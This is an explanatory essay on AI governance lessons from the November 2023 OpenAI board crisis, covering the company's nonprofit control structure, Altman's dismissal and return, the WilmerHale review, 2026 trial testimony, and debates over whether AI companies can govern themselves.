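# Lessons for AI governance from the OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

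## OpenAI's structure and the five days in November 2023

OpenAI is the American artificial intelligence company that developed ChatGPT, a chatbot released in November 2022. It has answered to the board of a charity since its founding. On Friday 17 November 2023, that board dismissed Sam Altman, OpenAI's co-founder and chief executive. Investors and almost the entire staff objected, and by the following Wednesday Altman had a deal to return and three of the four directors who had removed him were set to leave. The episode matters to AI governance because OpenAI had presented the board's power over its chief executive as a safeguard against reckless AI development.

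### The charity and the capped-profit company

Altman, Elon Musk and a group of Silicon Valley investors and entrepreneurs founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit corporation under Delaware law. They wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, and they wanted nobody to have a claim on the profits. Altman said in an interview that month, "It's not like we have a duty to shareholders" (quoted in Fan and Nguyen, 2025, *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*). The nonprofit's most recent tax return at the time of the crisis still described its mission as building AI "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (Fortune, 2023).

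Donations did not cover OpenAI's costs. The founders had pledged $1 billion, but by OpenAI's own count only about $130 million arrived, according to The Economist's *OpenAI's weird governance structure meant investors had no say*. In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) said that it would need billions of dollars for computing power and staff, and that no existing legal form let it raise that much while keeping the mission first. It therefore created OpenAI LP, a limited partnership that it described as a "capped-profit" company.

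Investors and employees could hold stakes in this company much as in any startup, but each stake could pay out only up to a fixed multiple of the money put in. The multiple was 100 for the first round of investors. OpenAI negotiated the cap with each investor and expected to set lower caps in later rounds. Any returns above the caps belonged to the charity. TechCrunch gave the example of a $10 million investment made in 2019, for which the cap would apply only after the stake had returned $1 billion. If the stake returned $1.5 billion, the charity would receive the last $500 million.

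A cap that high limits nobody's returns until the company has succeeded on an enormous scale, as some critics said at the time. The Economist reported a rule change that would raise the cap by 20% a year from 2025, which, if compounded, would double it in about four years. Drawing on 2023 reporting, Not For Private Gain, a campaign against OpenAI's later restructuring, says the charity held roughly 2% of the equity, plus the right to all profits above the caps. Nearly all of the charity's financial interest therefore depended on profits exceeding those caps.

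Microsoft became OpenAI's largest investor. It put in $1 billion in 2019 and had committed about $13 billion by 2023, much of it as cloud computing instead of cash. Its returns were capped, but it also had a licence to build products on OpenAI's technology and could keep the revenue from them. The licence covered only "pre-AGI" technology, because OpenAI had promised that AGI would serve the charity and the rest of humanity, not the investors. The charity's board decided when a system counted as AGI, so a handful of directors could have cut Microsoft off from whatever OpenAI built next.

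Both arrangements have since ended. OpenAI replaced the capped-profit company with a public benefit corporation in October 2025. According to The Decoder, Microsoft's new licence runs to 2032 regardless of how far the technology advances.

### What the board could lawfully do

OpenAI was under nonprofit control, meaning that a charity's board had the final say over the profit-making company beneath it. *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* (Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz, 2024) describes the chain of entities through which this worked. The charity, OpenAI, Inc., owned and controlled a small company called OpenAI GP LLC. This company was the general partner of OpenAI LP, meaning the partner that ran the business, and it also managed the subsidiary in which Microsoft held its minority stake. The charity's board therefore governed every layer. Investors had no seats on the board and no vote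 on who sat there.

Boards ordinarily have the power to dismiss a chief executive. DarrowEverett's law firm note *Lessons For Founders From Sam Altman's Short-Lived OpenAI Ouster* explains that Delaware law leaves the appointment and removal of officers to the directors unless a company's documents provide otherwise. In most startups, though, venture investors sit on the board, and the founding documents often require shareholders' consent for certain decisions. OpenAI's charity had no shareholders. Its January 2016 bylaws also let a majority of directors add or remove other directors without advance warning or a formal meeting. On a board of six, four directors could therefore remove the chief executive and the chairman on the same afternoon.

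The board's powers had limits. Aprill and her colleagues point out that to change the charity's purposes or dissolve it, the board would have had to follow procedures that typically require notice to regulators, and the existing assets would have had to stay in charitable use.

Directors of an ordinary company owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty of care and loyalty, to the company and its shareholders, while directors of a charity owe it to the charity's purpose. OpenAI's certificate of incorporation states that its purpose is to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology that will benefit the public. Investors in the capped-profit company had accepted in writing that the company's obligation to its charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". This warning appeared in large purple boxes at the start of their paperwork. The operating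 agreement of the company's subsidiary also advised them to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation".

Very few people could go to court to enforce the directors' duty. In a nonprofit corporation, typically only the directors and the state attorney general have standing to sue, according to a Harvard Law Review chapter, *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*. For OpenAI, that meant the attorneys general of Delaware, where it was incorporated, and California, where it was headquartered. Anyone else who thought the board had strayed from the mission could only ask one of them to act, as the consumer group Public Citizen later did in a letter to California's attorney general. Because the attorneys general could sue, The Economist slightly overstated the problem when it described the board as "answerable only to itself", but Aprill and her colleagues doubted that regulators with depleted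 budgets could intervene effectively.

### The six directors

The board had six members at the start of 17 November. Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd had resigned before the crisis.

| Director | Position | Independent, by OpenAI's account | Part in the dismissal | On the new board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | No | Lost his job and his seat | No |
| Greg Brockman | President of OpenAI and chairman of the board | No | Absent; lost the chair and his seat | No |
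| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist of OpenAI | No | In favour | No |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer site | Yes | In favour | Yes |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | Yes | In favour | No |
| Helen Toner | Researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology | Yes | In favour | No |

Board independence, in the sense that matters for oversight, means having no financial or personal ties that would bias a director's judgement of management. OpenAI used a narrower test, calling three directors independent because they did not work for the company and held no equity in it. This test did not cover friendships, grudges or outside business interests.

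In its statement on the day of the firing, OpenAI (2023) said that a majority of the board was independent, but this had become true only that day. Until Altman and Brockman left the board, three of its six directors were independent. Those three could not have outvoted the three insiders, so the dismissal depended on Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and employee.

### From Friday to Wednesday

The board told Altman of its decision on a video call at about noon, California time, on Friday 17 November. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had learned of it only a few minutes earlier. The public statement said that a board review had found Altman "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but it gave no examples. The details behind this charge came out slowly, and people still dispute them. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.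 The board removed Brockman as chair but meant to keep him as an employee. He resigned within hours, and three senior researchers also left.

In Microsoft's first public response, *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella*, Nadella (2023) reassured customers that a long-term agreement gave the company "full access to everything we need" and that it remained committed to "Mira and the team". By Saturday, the press was reporting that investors and staff were pushing for Altman's return and the board's resignation, and that the board was discussing both.

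On Sunday Altman went back to OpenAI's offices to negotiate. Murati was by then trying to rehire him. According to the Chinese outlet Phoenix Technology (凤凰网科技), she told a conference in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not moved quickly to restore him. The directors refused to rehire Altman and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, who became the second interim chief executive in three days. Nadella responded that night with a post saying that he looked forward to getting to know Shear, and that Altman and Brockman, "together with colleagues", would be joining Microsoft to run a new AI research team.

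That offer gave the staff an alternative to staying at OpenAI. On Monday 20 November an open letter to the board began to circulate inside the company, with Murati's name first. Its signatories demanded that the board appoint two new lead independent directors and then resign, and that Altman and Brockman return. For the new directors they proposed Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Will Hurd, a former OpenAI director. They added that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for every OpenAI employee.

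Accounts of the letter give different totals, mostly because people kept signing. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023) reports about 500 signatures at first and more than 700 by Monday afternoon, from a staff of about 770. Fan and Nguyen use an intermediate count of nearly 670 out of 700. The best figure is 747 of 770, or 97%, by the end of Monday, from *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), a Financial Times report in The Irish Times.

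The signatories wrote that they "may choose to resign", according to the text printed in InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*. That is a little softer than the threat to quit that much of the press described. How many would have left is unknown. According to the Financial Times report, the directors were at that point prepared to see how many would.

But the board's position was quickly getting worse. Sutskever apologised publicly for his part in the firing and signed the letter, which left three directors holding out. Venture investors were looking for legal ways to force the board to reverse its decision, and one person at a fund said a suit could come the next day, without saying what kind. An investor who had agreed in writing to put the mission first, and who had no standing to enforce the charity's duties, would have had a difficult case. Rival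 AI companies were trying to recruit OpenAI's researchers and taking calls from its customers. Nadella said he would back Altman whether Altman worked at OpenAI or at Microsoft.

Late on Tuesday 21 November, Pacific time, OpenAI announced an "agreement in principle" for Altman to return as chief executive. Brockman would also return. The new initial board would have three members: Taylor as chair, Larry Summers, a former US Treasury Secretary, and D'Angelo, the only director to stay on. The old directors also won concessions. Neither Altman nor Brockman got his board seat back, and Altman accepted an investigation into the events, which the law firm WilmerHale later carried out. Nadella welcomed the new board as a first step towards "more stable, well-informed, and effective governance".

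The handover became formal a week later, on 29 November, when Altman and Taylor sent messages to staff. Murati returned to her previous post, and Microsoft, which had never been represented on the board, gained a non-voting observer. Altman wrote that OpenAI had not lost a single employee or customer.

### A power that did not hold

In June 2023, five months before the board dismissed him, Altman told Bloomberg, "The board can fire me, I think that's important." *Sam Altman's Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse* (Guest and Meaker, 2023) pairs that remark with a reply from the philosopher Toby Ord: "It turns out that they couldn't fire him, and that was bad." The board did have the legal power to fire him, and it used that power. The bylaws gave it to a majority of directors, the investors had signed away any say in the matter, and no court or regulator stepped in. But the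 dismissal lasted less than five days, and most of the directors behind it lost their seats.

Some observers blame this on the directors, who they think held a sound power and mishandled it. More pessimistic observers take the outcome as evidence that AI companies cannot be trusted to govern themselves, whoever sits on their boards, because the people with money and skills at stake will override any internal check that threatens either. Public Citizen leaned this way in its letter, concluding from Altman's return that "the nonprofit is the subordinate partner". That comes close to alleging board capture, in which a board in practice serves the managers or investors it should be overseeing. Reformers reply that control by a mission-bound board can work if the board has a better legal and financial footing than OpenAI's had in 2023. Some critics do not want it to work, because they think it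 is dangerous to let a few unelected directors, whom almost nobody can sue, upend a company of this size in an afternoon.

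## Did the board fail, or was it defeated?

One view is that the OpenAI board's power to fire Altman was sound but the directors used it badly. They warned almost nobody, gave Altman no hearing and never explained in public what he had done. The former directors answer that Altman had made ordinary oversight impossible and would have blocked a more orderly process. Most of the evidence emerged later, from a law firm's review in 2024 and sworn testimony in 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI came to trial.

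### The case against the directors

On 20 November 2023, before the crisis was resolved, MacLellan (2023), in *OpenAI made 5 huge governance missteps*, collected objections from people who study or sit on boards. Evan Epstein, who directs a business law centre at UC Law San Francisco, was astonished that the directors had acted without their chairman and surprised every major investor. The board had no duty to consult investors, but their opposition soon helped to undo its decision. Jo-Ellen Pozner, a management professor at Santa Clara University, objected to the Friday afternoon announcement, which gave staff no time to absorb or discuss the news. She thought the board might have made the right decision but undermined its own goals by carrying it out badly.

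Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors, now says much the same. He testified in May 2026 that his colleagues had rushed the process, lacked experience and accepted "legal advice that wasn't very good", according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. Microsoft's Satya Nadella called the firing "amateur city" at the same trial, but his company had billions of dollars at stake. Sutskever's criticism carries more weight because he voted for the dismissal and still defends his reasons for it.

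The board rushed only at the end. Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year and had compiled a 52-page document of evidence, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). The directors then acted on the evidence without having anyone independent test the claims or giving Altman a chance to answer them.

Their silence afterwards probably hurt them more. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that Mira Murati, their own interim chief executive, pressed them for a fuller justification than the public statement gave. Nadella testified that he "never got clarity" about the alleged lack of candour. The journalist Ronan Farrow, who later investigated the firing, said in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI* that this lack of transparency let Altman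 tell investors the board had fired him over something "vaporous".

The directors may still have had grounds to dismiss Altman. In *Corporate Governance Lessons from the OpenAI Controversy* (CLS Blue Sky Blog), the lawyers Michael Peregrine and Robert Louthian and the governance scholar Charles Elson argue that a board must monitor its chief executive however valuable he is, and that serious doubts about his candour could justify dismissal. They also argue that a board should reverse its decision if it acted on bad information, but will almost always lose credibility if it does so mainly because of outside pressure. The old directors agreed to Altman's return before anyone had investigated him, so they had learned nothing that cleared him.

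### Why the directors did not warn Altman

Tasha McCauley, who voted for the dismissal as a director, testified that OpenAI's nonprofit had been "structured to resist pressure from investors", but that it also needed management to keep the board informed. By 2023, she said, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us." The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that she described three sets of concerns: resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from OpenAI's own senior leaders. Her argument is serious because outside directors with jobs elsewhere learn most of what they know about a company from its managers. If the chief executive misleads them, they cannot correct the problem by asking him more questions.

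The directors also feared that Altman would stop them. Sutskever testified that the independent directors had asked him to prepare his document, and he sent it only to them. The *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* records why he kept it from Altman: "he would just find a way to make them disappear", meaning the discussions about removing him. This fear was reasonable, because the dismissal would have failed if Altman had won back any of the four directors who backed it.

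That explains why the directors kept quiet until they had voted. It does not explain why they kept quiet afterwards, when Altman no longer had a vote and could not stop them from publishing. They may have done so partly because most or all of the screenshots in Sutskever's document came from Murati. Publishing them would have shown the staff that their new chief executive had supplied the case against Altman. The directors could also have put Altman on leave while outside lawyers examined the evidence, which would have given him a hearing without leaving him in charge.

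### What the WilmerHale review found

The investigation that Altman accepted as part of his return began on 8 December 2023, when a special committee of the new board retained the law firm WilmerHale. Its lawyers conducted dozens of interviews, including with former directors and executives, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. On 8 March 2024 OpenAI published a summary, which contains several findings that people often conflate.

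WilmerHale found that a breakdown in trust between the old board and Altman had led to his firing. It also found that the board's statement of 17 November "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales", which means the directors had given their real reasons. The summary of its review contains no finding on whether Altman had in fact misled them.

WilmerHale agreed with the critics on procedure. It found that the board had dismissed Altman on a shortened timetable, without telling key stakeholders in advance, conducting a full inquiry or giving him a chance to respond. The board had expected the dismissal to ease internal management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company.

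WilmerHale found that the board "acted within its broad discretion" in firing Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". This means the directors could lawfully have fired him or kept him, just as an employer may dismiss a manager for a run of small untruths or keep him with a warning. WilmerHale did not find that firing him was a mistake, or that it was wise. Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024) therefore misreads this as a finding that the board should not have fired him.

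In Altman's defence, people most often quote WilmerHale's finding that the board's decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security". WilmerHale also found that the directors had not acted over the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or its statements to investors, customers and partners. This contradicts a popular theory from the week of the crisis that they had acted because Altman was commercialising the technology too fast. The former directors agree in their own accounts that the issue was honesty.

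But a chief executive's honesty with his board can matter to safety even if no director thinks a particular product is dangerous. Helen Toner, another of the four directors, says that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. If so, the directors could not know whether those processes worked, and might have had no safety concerns because they had heard nothing alarming. According to Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*, Murati also testified that Altman had not been truthful about whether a new model needed review by OpenAI's deployment safety board, an internal group that examines risky releases.

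David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told the jury that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Musk's lawyers had paid him at least $300,000 by then, and his answer assumed that their version of the facts was true. His reasoning is still sound, because a false report about a safety check denies the board the chance to ask for one.

### Who oversaw the investigators

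Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who ran the special committee, owed their board seats to the deal that restored Altman. Nadella acknowledged at the trial that he and his colleagues had discussed 14 possible directors in case Altman came back. They vetoed at least two, and one of the 14 later joined the board. Nadella described their input as suggestions. Taylor and Summers say that the old board, including Toner and McCauley, had asked them to serve. Even so, if they had found that Altman had to go, they would have been condemning the deal that gave them their seats.

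The form of the review has since caused more trouble. In April 2026, Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in The New Yorker's *Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?* that WilmerHale had delivered its findings orally, with no written report. In The Verge's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, Farrow contrasted OpenAI's summary of about 800 words with the hundreds of pages published after the same firm's investigations of Enron and WorldCom, two companies that collapsed in accounting scandals. Lawyers sometimes report orally so that opponents in later litigation have no document to demand, but this also leaves regulators and later directors without a report to read.

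It is also unclear who heard the findings. Altman told Farrow he believed everyone who joined the board afterwards had received the briefing. A person with direct knowledge told the reporters this was a lie, though Farrow acknowledged that Altman might have been misinformed. If the anonymous source is right, some directors now supervising Altman have never heard what the investigators concluded about him.

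Taylor and Summers defended the review in a May 2024 article in The Economist. They described WilmerHale as a prestigious firm and said that Toner and McCauley had provided "ample input", which they had carefully considered. OpenAI says that the committee gave the lawyers the resources and authority they needed. It also counts in the review's favour that Adam D'Angelo, who had voted to fire Altman, was still on the board when Taylor announced that it had unanimously endorsed Altman's leadership. And a firm determined to clear Altman would be unlikely to uphold the old board's authority and the accuracy of its statement. Doubts about the review's independence therefore apply less to the published findings, several of which are consistent with the former directors' account, than to what OpenAI left out. The summary does not describe any act of Altman's that made the board lose trust in him.

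### The allegations and the replies

Toner supplied some of those particulars in May 2024. She and McCauley had just defended the dismissal in an Economist article arguing that AI companies need outside regulation. In a podcast interview, excerpted in *Helen Toner ex OpenAI board member we learned about ChatGPT*, she made four specific claims:

- The board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.
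- Altman did not tell the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture fund bearing the company's name, while presenting himself as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI.
- He misinformed the board about safety processes on several occasions.
- After she published a research paper, he lied to other directors in an attempt to push her off the board.

Taylor and Summers replied in an article that they did not accept the two former directors' claims, and that they had found Altman "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues" in six months of almost daily contact. They said OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, using a model that had already been available for more than eight months. They also wrote that the review had rejected the idea that "any kind" of AI safety concern had made it necessary to replace Altman.

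This reply does not resolve most of the dispute. Staff regarded ChatGPT as a minor release, which may explain why nobody told the board but does not contradict Toner's account that nobody did. Altman's openness with directors who had just endorsed him is weak evidence about how he treated the directors who fired him. WilmerHale's list of things that did not cause the firing includes statements to investors, customers and business partners, but not the statements to the board that Toner complained about. The words "any kind" are also broader than the published finding, which concerned product safety and security.

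Farrow and Marantz's New Yorker investigation added interviews with more than a hundred people and memos that Sutskever and others had compiled. They described "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations" (quoted in Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness*, 2026) and did not find one decisive act. Altman told them that his tendency to please people and avoid conflict had caused problems, particularly earlier in his career.

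A month later, several of the people involved testified under oath. Musk accused OpenAI, Altman and Brockman of abandoning the charitable purpose for private gain, and his lawyers used the 2023 firing to attack Altman's character. Toner repeated that she had learned of ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026).

| Witness | Testimony about Altman | Ties that bear on it | Reported by |
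|---|---|---|---|
| Helen Toner | She was not surprised to hear of ChatGPT from Twitter, because she was used to a poorly informed board | Voted to fire him; lost her seat | Robertson and Lopatto |
| Tasha McCauley | His behaviour caused "repeated crisis events", and the board heard that others were copying his dishonesty | Voted to fire him; lost her seat | The Mendocino Voice |
| Mira Murati | He said "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" | Supported his return; co-founded another AI company | Khaleej Times |
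| Ilya Sutskever | He showed a "consistent pattern of lying" and set executives against one another | Voted to fire him, then backed his return; owns about $7 billion of OpenAI; founded another AI company | Reuters |
| Shivon Zilis, a former director | The board "voiced extreme concern" that ChatGPT had come out without any communication to it | Works for Musk's company Neuralink; mother of four of his children | Khaleej Times |

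The agreement among these five witnesses is impressive, but they are not all independent sources. Sutskever got most of his screenshots from Murati, and the two then strengthened the board's existing doubts, so some of what Toner and McCauley believed in November 2023 traces back to Murati's records. But neither Murati nor Sutskever had an obvious reason to help Musk. Sutskever's fortune depends heavily on OpenAI's success, and he hurt Musk's case by testifying that nobody had promised Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit.

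Altman denied the central charge, saying, "I was not trying to deceive the board" (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). He spoke of "misunderstandings", said he was unaware of some of the specific accusations and called his removal an "incredible betrayal". When Musk's lawyer asked whether he had misled people in business, Altman first answered that he was an honest and trustworthy businessperson. When pressed, he said, "I do not think so" (Hairsine, 2026, *OpenAI boss Sam Altman says Musk wanted control of company*). Taylor again vouched for him, testifying that Altman had been "forthright" with the current board.

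The verdict in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI did not settle whether Altman lied to his directors or whether they were right to fire him. On 18 May 2026, a nine-person jury deliberated for two hours and unanimously found that Musk had sued after a three-year limit had run out. The jury was advisory, but the judge agreed and dismissed his claims as untimely, according to *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026). Musk said he would appeal. Even a ruling on the merits would have addressed only whether OpenAI had betrayed a charitable trust and enriched its leaders.

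### Would a better-run dismissal have held?

If the lesson of the crisis is about the directors' conduct, a competent board with the same powers should have been able to enforce the dismissal. Some evidence supports this. Most of the employees who signed the letter had never seen Sutskever's document, and a published account of it might have dissuaded some of them. The directors also prepared badly for resistance. Sutskever testified that he avoided the internet for most of the weekend after the vote and did not know at first that Microsoft was offering to take on the staff. The remaining directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees, would have taken over OpenAI's leadership, but they did so after firing the chief executive, when they needed a plan beforehand.

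This account does not explain Murati's and Sutskever's behaviour as easily. They knew the case against Altman better than anyone because they had assembled it, and Sutskever said they had discussed removing him "for a long time". Yet both signed the letter demanding his return. Murati testified that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". Sutskever said he had signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Neither said that the evidence had turned out to be wrong. A fuller explanation would have told them nothing new. They changed their minds because the staff might leave and OpenAI might collapse. A more careful board would have faced the same threat, perhaps from fewer people.

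## The case that AI companies cannot govern themselves

If even a careful board would have faced the same threat from its staff, the fault may lie in relying on self-governance, where a company restrains its own conduct through its structure, board and policies without outside compulsion. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who voted to fire Altman, reached this conclusion in an article in The Economist in May 2024.

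### The former directors' argument

Toner and McCauley (2024) argue in *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board* that if any company could have governed itself while developing advanced AI safely and ethically, it would have been OpenAI. Their reason is that OpenAI began as a charity with a mission to benefit everyone, and the charity stayed in charge when investors came in. McCauley joined the board in 2018 and Toner in 2021, and both were cautiously optimistic that OpenAI's structure could become a blueprint for other companies.

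The former board members think profit incentives prevailed at OpenAI anyway. They write that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives", a weaker claim than that every company will always give in. Part of their evidence comes from after the crisis. Business Insider's *Former OpenAI board members say the company can't be trusted to govern* (2024) quotes them as saying that Altman's return to the board and the departure of senior safety staff "bode ill" for the experiment in self-governance. They also repeated allegations about Altman's conduct, which the new board did not accept.

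Toner and McCauley extend the argument to other AI companies, which face the same commercial pressure. *The Illusion of Self-Governance in AI and the Need for Regulation* (2024), a Digital Speaker blog post summarising their article, reports that they thought many private efforts to build AI responsibly were genuine. But without outside oversight, nobody can hold the companies to their promises. Toner and McCauley conclude that governments must start building effective regulation now. They reject regulating AI as lightly as the internet was regulated in the 1990s, and cite seat belts and safe milk as examples of what regulation has improved. They suggest transparency requirements and incident tracking so that governments can see what is going on.

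They also concede that badly designed laws could burden smaller companies and so hold back competition and innovation. They warn policymakers to watch for loopholes, "moats" that protect early movers from competition, and regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of its regulator. They want policymakers to write the rules independently of the leading AI companies. A month earlier, the US Department of Homeland Security had set up an AI safety advisory board whose 22 members included Altman and the chief executives of Nvidia and Alphabet.

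Toner and McCauley have a personal reason to favour this account, since it attributes to incentives a failure that many people blame on the two of them. The account also needs to explain how investors' interest in profit could have defeated the directors, which is not obvious because OpenAI's investors had no vote and no seats on the board.

### How profit pressure reached the board

Most theory about companies losing their social purpose concerns shareholders. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for the gradual loss of a company's social commitments under market pressure. In their account, this pressure comes through takeovers. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* describes how a bidder offers shareholders a premium because it expects to make more money by running the company in a "dirty" way, for instance by polluting. Each shareholder weighs the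 premium against the social damage, but counts the damage only to the extent that they feel responsible for it.

Suppose a shareholder would give up $1,000 to prevent the damage and stands to gain $10 from the bid. If the decision were theirs alone, they would refuse. But in a company with very many shareholders, the chance that their shares decide the outcome might be one in 100,000. Refusing is then worth one cent to them, against a gain of $10, so they sell. Directors who want to keep control anticipate this and adopt the dirty strategy before a bidder can. Many directors also think the law obliges them to maximise shareholder value, so they can adopt the strategy even with no credible bidder.

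OpenAI had closed this route. Nobody could buy control of the charity because it had no shares, and its directors owed their fiduciary duty to its mission. Hart and Zingales themselves suggest a board modelled on a charitable foundation as one defence for founders who want to keep a company clean.

But OpenAI still needed researchers and computing power. Startups rarely have the cash to pay for either in full, and banks are reluctant to lend to them because their prospects are uncertain. OpenAI therefore gave its employees and Microsoft a stake in its future profits. The Harvard Law Review calls employees or suppliers "superstakeholders" when a company cannot do without them and they hold a large stake in its profits.

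Equity gives employees and suppliers a motive to resist the board. An employee paid only a salary, or a supplier owed a fixed sum, usually wants the company to remain stable. With equity, they gain far more if the company takes a risk that pays off. Unlike ordinary shareholders, they can also resist by stopping work or supply.

In February 2024 OpenAI completed a deal that let employees sell equity to the venture firm Thrive Capital at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up about 176% from $29 billion the previous year. *Amoral Drift* gives the rise as "nearly 300%", perhaps because the new valuation was 2.76 times the old one. An employee whose stake was worth $1 million at the earlier price could have sold it for about $2.76 million, assuming no dilution.

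The sale closed three months after the crisis, so staff could not count on that price in November. They had reason to worry about getting nothing, because after the firing outside investors were pulling out of deals to buy employees' equity and considering whether to value OpenAI's equity at zero.

Microsoft also had both a motive and the means to press the board to reverse the firing. Its share price fell when the news broke, and OpenAI ran on its computers. Altman once told an interviewer that losing access to Microsoft's servers would effectively paralyse OpenAI's work. Microsoft's offer to hire the whole staff put enough pressure on the board that Microsoft did not need to cut off that access.

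In *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023), Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard expert on corporate governance, treated Microsoft's offer to hire Altman and his team as a kind of takeover. The legal scholar Matteo Gatti, reviewing the piece for Jotwell, explains Tallarita's point that Microsoft would in effect have bought OpenAI without paying its shareholders. If a company's value lies in what its people know, a competitor can hire them and ignore the company's restrictions on itself, however strict they are.

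### Money, loyalty and the missing explanation

This mechanism fits what happened, but so do others. *Amoral Drift* itself "can only speculate" about why the board lost. Employees may have signed the letter out of loyalty to Altman, or because the directors had not told them what he had done. They may also have believed in the mission and thought it would fail because OpenAI was about to collapse. Checking whether people with larger stakes were more likely to sign would do little to separate these motives, because nearly everyone signed.

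Employees' threat to follow Altman to Microsoft also made more financial sense as a way to get the board to back down than as a plan to carry out. Anyone who went would have left their OpenAI equity behind in a company with hardly anyone working there, and would have lost a great deal of money unless Microsoft compensated them.

The employees' motive for rebelling has little bearing on whether the board could have held out, because the company would have been left without staff whether they quit out of loyalty or over money. But the motive does affect the remedy. If equity was the cause, a future AI company should pay people differently. If staff rebelled because nobody gave them a reason for the firing, the directors could have done much better by publishing one, and the case for giving up on self-governance is weaker.

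The crisis is also less direct evidence about safety than many people assume. WilmerHale found that safety concerns did not prompt the firing, and OpenAI published that finding eight days before Tallarita (2024) wrote that the board had tried to fire Altman "due to safety concerns". So the episode does not show that investors and staff overrode a decision to hold back a dangerous model, and nobody knows whether OpenAI's employees would have rebelled against such a decision. Still, a board that cannot remove its chief executive will have trouble enforcing its other decisions, because the executive has less reason to obey it.

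### Would a stricter company survive?

Toner and McCauley generalise from one company, and their argument depends heavily on OpenAI having been the best case. But according to Gatti, Tallarita thought the designers of OpenAI's structure did not go very far, possibly because they had no real incentive to write an airtight ban on pursuing profit after such large investments. If that is right, the failure of OpenAI's board is weaker evidence of what a stricter structure could do.

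But Tallarita also argued that stricter structures would struggle because investors want profits. A company that had credibly promised to forgo profits whenever safety required it would raise less money than a rival that stayed vague. Because the most advanced models cost enormous sums to build, the stricter company would probably fall behind, leaving companies with looser rules in the lead. This argument applies to every AI company that depends on private capital, so it supports the general conclusion better than the OpenAI crisis does.

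There is some evidence against this view. Foundations control companies in many European countries, and the limited research on these companies finds that they are fairly profitable and seem to be socially valuable. So a business can make money for a long time under a board with a charitable purpose. It is less clear that this would work for a company that has to raise billions of dollars from outside investors and pay scarce researchers in equity.

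Tallarita drew five lessons from the crisis, which Board Agenda summarised in December 2023:

- A company that is serious about a social purpose must limit the power of both its investors and its executives.
- Even a creative structure will struggle to contain the profit motive, and nobody has yet designed one that is proof against amoral drift.
- Independent directors are not enough. They also need reasons to pursue the social goal, such as outside scrutiny of their decisions or suitable incentives.
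- Making safety profitable is the best hope for private governance, if private governance can work at all.
- AI companies should take great care over who sits on the board, and choose people who see the risks differently from the developers.

Tallarita thought that the old board may have been too close to the developers in outlook, because it contained so many AI experts, and that the more conventional businesspeople who replaced it might have the same problem. His view complicates the usual story that the old board was too far removed from the business.

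In March 2024 Tallarita added that shielding a board from investors leaves nobody to stop the board from straying. A contract could forbid particular transactions, such as licensing technology to for-profit firms or granting stock options to executives. It could not specify in advance whom to hire as chief executive or when to fire them, which was the decision at issue in November 2023. He wanted AI companies to disclose as much as listed companies do, and to give outsiders both the legal power and a strong incentive to enforce the mission. He also acknowledged that the problem might have no solution. Elon Musk took it upon himself to enforce OpenAI's mission from outside, with more money and motivation than almost any other outsider could have had. Even he got no ruling on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, because he sued too late.

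*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* considers another approach, which is to tie the number of shares employees receive to safety. After a set period, typically three years, an employee would receive more shares if the company had met its safety goals and fewer if there had been accidents. This might work for harms that show up quickly, such as biased outputs or copyright violations. It would do little about dangers that emerge decades later, and few recruits would agree to wait decades for their pay. Safety is also hard to measure, so whoever measured it would have great power over everyone's pay. If the company's own board did the measuring, a board that had drifted from the mission could mark the targets as met.

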